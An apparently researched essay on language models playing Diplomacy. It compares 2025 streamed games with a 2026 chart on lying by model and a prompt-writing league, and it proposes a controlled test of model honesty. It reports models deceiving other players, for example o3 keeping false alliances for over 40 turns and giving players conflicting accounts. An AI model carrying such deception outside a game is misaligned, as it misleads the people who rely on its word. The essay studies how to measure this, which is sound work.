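In the other game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, and Turkey agreed, although it could have defended itself. Russia took Constantinople and then moved on Ankara. By the fall of 1905 Turkey had one unit left, which it agreed to disband in exchange for an "honourable exit". It also volunteered some intelligence about Italy.

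The researchers conclude that Kimi-K2 dominates weaker models and gives in to stronger ones. That is possible, but the two games also differed in country, position and year, and the researchers chose them because they were striking. One could test the idea by replaying the same Turkish position many times, with o3 as Russia in some runs and Devstral-Small in others.

There is better evidence that models differ in tone. A program scored messages for aggression in 20 games per model. By its scores, Qwen3 became more hostile as the game went on, while Kimi-K2 started out hostile and then leveled off. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small stayed mild throughout. Li and colleagues found that models also differ in the negotiation tactics they use.

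### The public games of June 2025

The best-known Diplomacy games between language models are a series that the online publication Every streamed on Twitch in June 2025. Duffy built the system, which later became the harness in the paper. According to Every's *AI Diplomacy*, 18 models took part, seven at a time, and each could send up to five messages per negotiation phase.

During the games, DeepSeek-R1 announced, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." Xataka On's *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play* reports that o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns and gave different players conflicting accounts of what was happening. Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote 300-word diplomatic messages and tended to be eliminated early. Gemini 2.5 Pro played well but fell for sophisticated manipulation.

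Claude Opus 4 became known as the pacifist. *AI Diplomacy*'s makers wrote on its Product Hunt page that the model refused to betray anyone even when it was losing, while o3 won by lying to other players and betraying them.

One measurement in the paper fits this description of Claude, though it concerns Claude's ratings of other players rather than its promises. As models gained centers, they generally began to rate everyone else as an enemy, and Claude Opus 4 was the only exception.

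The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* mentions dozens of games, some lasting up to 36 hours. If there were 30, each of the 18 models would have played in about 12 on average, with different countries and opponents. The article describes incidents from the games but doesn't count how many promises the models made and kept. Nothing suggests that the models were trained between games, and a few wins by o3 can't show that it won by lying, so this evidence doesn't support the subtitle's claim that the most successful models "learned to lie".

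Every marked its article as updated on September 20, 2026. The list of players still ends with models from mid-2025, so the update doesn't show how newer models play.

### A different picture in late 2026

In September 2026, an account called sensho posted a chart about lying and skill among AI models that play Diplomacy. According to the post, Claude models lied and betrayed the most, lying increased with skill except among GPT models, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the strongest player and did not lie much.

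This is nearly the opposite of the 2025 stories, in which Claude wouldn't betray anyone and an OpenAI model schemed the most. But the data and method behind the chart don't seem to be public. Without them, nobody can check how many games each model played, who its opponents were, what instructions it received, or what counted as a lie. The claim about GPT-6 Astra's strength is plausible, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports leading results on many other tasks, but those results aren't evidence about its honesty.

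If both accounts are roughly right, one explanation for the difference is that the models changed. Claude Opus 4 and the Claude models of September 2026 are more than a year apart, as are o3 and GPT-6 Astra.

Claude models may have become more competitive, but the evidence is limited. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, a table of public results for 15 models, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 57%, just behind o3 at 58% and Gemini 3 Pro at 60%. A model that always preferred peace to winning would probably not score that well. However, the table doesn't define the percentage, and it has no data on lying.

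Results depend heavily on the setup. o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick came within about two points of o3 in the games against Devstral-Small, but they are 13 and 20 percentage points behind it in the CodeSOTA table.

Different instructions could also explain the reversal. The 2025 experiments showed that instructions can turn a passive model aggressive, and some models respond to them more than others. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* describes GPT-5 as highly steerable and recommends Claude 4 to people with less time to write a good prompt. A test that instructs every model to win at all costs partly measures how closely each one follows that instruction.

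Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, a public league that had reached round 475 in late 2026, comes close to isolating the effect of instructions. Participants compete by writing instructions for Claude, which plays every seat not taken by a simple scripted program. The highest rating is 1158 and the lowest is 850. Some of that gap is luck, but it suggests that instructions matter a lot even when the model stays the same.

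Players in the league can also attach formal pledges to their messages, such as a promise to keep the peace, stay out of a province or support another player. A program checks these pledges against the orders and marks each broken one on the map as a "stab", which means no judge has to interpret promises. The program can't tell a lie from a mistake, so a player that misreads the board may be marked for a stab it didn't intend.

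The results also depend on the opponents. A strong player gets many chances to attack six copies of a weak model, while six strong opponents may punish its attacks. We don't know which kind of opponents played in the games behind the chart.

The chart's meaning depends on how it defines a lie. If it counted lies per game, strong players would collect more lies even if they lied at the same rate as everyone else, because they survive longer and write more messages. If it counted broken promises, weak models would look more dishonest than they are because they bungle more orders, so a rise in lying with skill would be stronger evidence of a real effect. The exception for GPT models could be a real difference in honesty, or they could be making fewer explicit promises to break.

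This problem extends beyond Diplomacy. In a master's thesis, Shi (2026) describes research on deception among language models as split into subfields that don't share benchmarks or vocabulary.

Current models can deceive when a game requires it. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes models carrying out secret schemes together in Blood on the Clocktower, where players on the evil team have to bluff. Diplomacy players can choose to be honest, so a good measurement of how often models lie there might reveal more about their inclinations.

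Existing tools would be good enough for a first attempt. Researchers could take a few dozen positions in which a player has just received an alliance offer, and replay each one with Claude Opus 4, o3 and their 2026 successors. Every model would face the same opponents and write down its plan before each message. Running each position once with neutral instructions and once with aggressive ones would show how much of the difference in behavior comes from the models rather than the instructions. The 2025 team replayed a single turn 120 times for under $10, although newer and larger models would cost more.
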